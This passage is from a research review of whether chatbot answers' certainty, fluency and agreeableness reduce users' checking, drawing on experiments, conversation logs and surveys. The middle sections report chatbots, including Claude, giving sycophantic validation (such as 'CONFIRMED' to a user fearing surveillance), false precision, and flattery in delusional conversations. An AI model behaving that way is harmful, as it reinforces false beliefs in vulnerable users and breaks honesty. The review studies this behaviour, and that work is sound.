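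Half of the participants would see a notice before they started. It would tell them that the researchers had chosen the wording at random, and that neither its smoothness nor its confidence had anything to do with whether an answer was right. The notice would be true, and it should stop people from treating the wording as a sign of accuracy. For certainty, the main possible results would be:

| Effect of certain wording without the notice | Effect with the notice | Likely explanation |
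|---|---|---|
| Less checking | Little or none | People took certainty as a sign of accuracy |
| Less checking | About the same | The wording works in another way, such as by raising fewer doubts to look into |
| None | None | The wording has no effect, or it has several that cancel out |

The explanation in the top row would hold only if people who saw the notice still varied in how much they checked. If the notice led nearly everyone to check everything, the wording could make little difference to how much they checked.

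Before the chatbot's first answer, participants would report their trust in AI and answer one question using only the documents. Their behaviour on that question would show how much they usually check, which is probably the most important hidden influence on the results. Half the participants would rate each answer for ease, certainty and agreement before the folder opened, and the other half would do so after their final choice, in case the ratings prompted checking. The agreement rating could use the statements on uncritical agreement that Rehani and colleagues developed.

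The researchers would first test whether each feature changed how often people opened the documents and how long they spent reading them. Random assignment makes these results trustworthy without assumptions about mediators. They would then compare the effects with and without the notice. Last, they would run the two regressions, including all three impressions together, and report how large ρ would have to be for each indirect effect to be zero. They would treat these estimates as the weakest evidence in the study because each impression may still influence the others.

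If wording affects checking as weakly as text colour affects belief, such a study would need about 1,860 people to detect the effect. It would need four times as many, about 7,400, to show that the notice removed the effect, because that test compares two differences, each based on half of the sample. Researchers with less money could leave out the notice and test only whether wording affects checking.

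## Records of real conversations

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the questions people answered. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes care a lot about some answers and little about others, and nobody has planted errors for them to find. Logs of their conversations show what they typed after reading an answer. If fluent, certain and agreeable answers make people think less in ordinary use, the logs should show people questioning those answers less often than others.

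### Replies to hedged and emphatic answers

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, tested this for expressed certainty, using 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The answers came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations.

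A language model labelled the replies. It counted a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and as accepting if the user carried on without doing either. About a quarter of the pairs didn't qualify, because the answer contained no checkable claim or the reply didn't engage with it. Of the remaining 368,644 replies, 28.7% showed scrutiny, meaning either checking or challenging.

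That seems high compared with the 1% of visits with an AI summary in which people clicked a source, but typing "Are you sure?" takes less effort than reading a source and only gets another answer from the same chatbot. Biswas and Lin also left out answers that got no reply, and many people leave after one answer. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that 63% contained only one message from the user.

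Biswas and Lin then compared users' replies to hedged and unhedged answers, adjusting for topic, length, position in the conversation and chatbot model. They report the result as a relative risk ratio, which for checking is the ratio of users who check to users who accept when answers are hedged, divided by the same ratio when they are not. A relative risk ratio of 1 means that hedges make no difference. It was 1.10 for checking (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.14) and 1.04 for challenging (1.01 to 1.07).

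Suppose that out of 100 people replying to unhedged answers, 12 check the answer, 16 challenge it and 72 accept it. With these ratios, 100 people replying to similar hedged answers would include about one more who checks, one fewer who accepts and the same number who challenge.

The results for emphatic wording are inconsistent. The ratio for checking was 0.96, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, so users may have checked emphatic answers slightly less or slightly more often than others. They challenged emphatic answers a little more often (1.08), which is the opposite of what the confidence heuristic predicts. Yet when Biswas and Lin analysed 11 models separately, users scrutinised emphatic answers less for six models and more for none. These separate analyses seem to cover only WildChat, which supplied about a third of the replies in the main analysis, so WildChat users may react differently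 from the others.

How users responded to hedged answers also depended on what they wanted. The table shows how much more or less often users checked and challenged hedged answers, in percentage points, by the topic of their first message.

| Topic | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| Seeking information | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Technical help | +1.3 | −2.9 |
| Practical guidance | −0.1 | +0.4 |
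| Self-expression | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The differences for practical guidance and self-expression were not statistically significant. In technical help, hedged answers drew less scrutiny overall, because the drop in challenges was larger than the rise in checks. This may be because people can try out technical advice. If the chatbot says that a fix will definitely work and it doesn't, the user can dispute the claim, whereas "it may be the cable" is hard to contradict.

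Biswas and Lin also measured how well an answer's features predict the reply, using a statistic called the AUC. For checking, a program estimates from an answer's features alone how likely the reply is to check that answer. When a reply that checks an answer is paired with one that doesn't, the AUC is the proportion of pairs in which the program gives the real check the higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5. Biswas and Lin averaged the scores for checking, challenging and accepting.

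The program scored 0.551 when given 11 features of each answer, including hedges, emphatic phrases, links and refusals. It scored 0.592 when given only the topic, the kind of request and the position in the conversation. With all of this plus the chatbot model and the answer's length, it scored only 0.621. None of the 11 features measured readability or agreement with the user, so these results can't show whether fluency or agreeableness matters.

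Whether users questioned the previous answer is a better clue to whether they will question the next one. A qualifying reply was 25.5 percentage points more likely to show scrutiny if the previous one had. Most of this difference arose because some conversations contained much more scrutiny than others throughout. Among conversations with at least five qualifying replies, the top tenth had scrutiny rates of about 71% or more. The users in those conversations may have been more careful, or the chatbot may have been making more mistakes.

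### Output that looks finished

Anthropic (2026) compared conversations with and without finished-looking output in its *AI Fluency Index*, where "fluency" means users' skill with AI. The company used a language model to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

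In conversations with artifacts, users were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points), at least in what they typed. But they were more likely to clarify their goal (14.7 points) and specify a format (14.5 points), so they weren't less involved in the work.

Anthropic suggests three explanations. Users may assume that polished output needs no further questions, which is close to the idea that ease reduces deliberation. Artifacts may come from tasks where facts matter less than appearance or function, such as designing an app screen. Or users may evaluate the output outside the conversation, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague.

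The last explanation is especially plausible for code, since running a program is usually a better test than asking the chatbot to justify it. Biswas and Lin found that 14.0% of longer technical conversations fell into the most sceptical tenth, compared with 5.2% of longer ones about writing. Some of those technical users had presumably tried the chatbot's suggestion and reported that it failed. Anthropic compared conversations about different tasks, so its figures can't separate these explanations.

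### Validation and users' approval

Conversations about personal matters provide more evidence on agreeableness. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Since they could seldom tell someone's values from a log, they mostly rated each conversation's potential to cause these outcomes.

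Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software.

Among conversations that might distort beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, such as replying "CONFIRMED" to someone who thought they were under surveillance. The second most common was false precision, meaning that Claude gave specific details about things nobody could know. These two mechanisms correspond fairly closely to agreeableness and expressed certainty. Users seldom tested their beliefs against reality in these conversations, and they rarely pushed back in conversations where Claude passed moral judgement on people.

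It's unclear whether validation stopped these people from thinking critically. The rating instructions gave validating questionable beliefs as an example of moderate distortion, so the method was bound to find a lot of validation. Most users also sought it, with questions such as "am I crazy?" Someone who badly wants confirmation is likely to prompt a validating answer and accept it without checking, even if the answer's wording makes no difference.

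Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. People usually don't know when they have come to believe something false, so they have no reason to complain. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or taken on a judgement that wasn't their own, perhaps because those signs often included regret.

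Only some users gave these ratings, and each rating covered a whole conversation. The ratings also can't show whether the same users would have preferred a more critical answer. Still, the result fits the experiments in which people rated affirming replies more highly.

Pushback can also cause sycophancy. A separate Anthropic report on personal guidance drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026. Willison (2026) quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. According to ThePrint, users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 7.9% of those about parenting, and many kept pressing until Claude took their side. If sycophancy discouraged people from questioning answers, we would expect unusually little pushback about relationships. A log would show users who kept pressing as challenging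 the chatbot repeatedly, but some were only trying to get it to agree.

Other logs show chatbots flattering users in conversations that involved delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. To judge whether this contributed to the delusions, researchers would also need to know how often chatbots flatter people who don't become deluded.

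*LLMs as Oracles* analysed 95,000 messages from 1,015 people in a longitudinal study. Those who used sycophantic or biased models asked AI for judgements and decisions more often. Agreeable answers may therefore affect whether people later try to reach their own conclusions, as well as how closely they examine the answer they are reading.

### Thoughts and checks that leave no record

Users don't type most of what they think about an answer. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with an AI about their own tasks and privately note their reasons and reactions as they went. Participants expressed dissatisfaction 1,000 times in their notes and 450 times in their messages from the same conversations. Many of the complaints were about style or relevance rather than accuracy. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that writing notes may also have made people more critical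 than usual. Even so, users can seem to accept an answer while privately objecting to it.

Potts and Sudhof's main finding is hard to interpret. They had a language model look for failures in 100,000 conversations, and it classified 79% of the failures as "invisible", meaning that the user gave no sign of a problem. In conversations with more than one user message, the figure was 50%. Someone who leaves after a bad answer may have believed it, or may have seen that it was useless and gone to a search engine.

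Potts and Sudhof describe a common failure they call "the confidence trap", in which a chatbot states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. Because the definition includes both certainty and acceptance, the number of such cases can't show that the certainty led users to accept the errors. To show that, researchers would also need to count the confident errors that users rejected and the hesitant errors that they accepted.

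They also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to less than 10%, and the language model still classified most of the failures as invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so none could have objected to them.

People may also check answers outside the conversation. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 68.0% said they always verify factual content and 51.6% said they always verify numbers. They may have exaggerated, as participants in the medical experiment seem to have done when they reported reading sources. But if users do even a small part of this checking outside the conversation, many answers that appear accepted in the logs will have been checked.

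Researchers usually can't tell from logs whether a user was wrong to accept an answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted the chatbot more were less accurate when its answer was wrong, but not when it was right. To distinguish overreliance from sensible delegation, researchers therefore need to work out which of the logged answers were correct.

The hardest problem is establishing whether hedges cause users to check more. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult or disputed questions, and people would probably query those answers however they were worded. Biswas and Lin's other results suggest that something like this happened. Users checked more (1.73) and challenged more (1.86) when answers had web links, in an analysis that controlled for the platform but not the exact model. A link should reduce the need to ask for a source, so it's more likely that contentious questions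 led chatbots to add links and users to argue. The association between hedges and checking may have a similar explanation.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If a chatbot is emphatic only when its answer is likely to be correct and hedges otherwise, users will have less to question in its emphatic answers. Controlling for broad categories such as "seeking information" can't remove the bias, because questions within a category vary in difficulty.

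### How the associations compare with the experiments

The association between hedges and checking is much smaller in the logs than in the medical experiment, where people said they searched the web for 34% of answers with first-person doubt and 23% of those without it. The odds of a reported search were therefore 1.7 times as high for answers with doubt (34/66 divided by 23/77). The corresponding ratio in the logs was 1.10.

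Measurement error probably explains part of this gap. Biswas and Lin detected hedges with a list of phrases, and in a check of about 20 flagged answers, 72% expressed uncertainty. If 30% of the unflagged answers also expressed uncertainty, a true difference of 11 percentage points would shrink to 11 × (0.72 − 0.30), or 4.6 points. That is still several times the difference of about one point in the example of 100 replies.

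The hedges and the checks also differed. In the logs, a hedge could appear anywhere in a long answer, not only in its opening words, and checking meant asking the same chatbot rather than searching the web. If hedges mainly lead people to search the web, they could have a large effect in ordinary use that would barely show up in the logs.

The *AI Fluency Index* reports a 3.7-point difference in fact-checking, which is larger than the difference for hedges, but no comparable experiment exists. Experiments on formatting have mostly measured trust, and an artifact differs from an ordinary answer in much more than its appearance.

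A chatbot company could test how hedges affect users in ordinary use by adding them to a random selection of live answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in checking from 12% to 13%, it would need about 17,000 replies in each group, a small number for a service with millions of users. Random assignment would rule out differences in the questions as an explanation. The company could also record clicks on sources, which the logs that Biswas and Lin used don't include.
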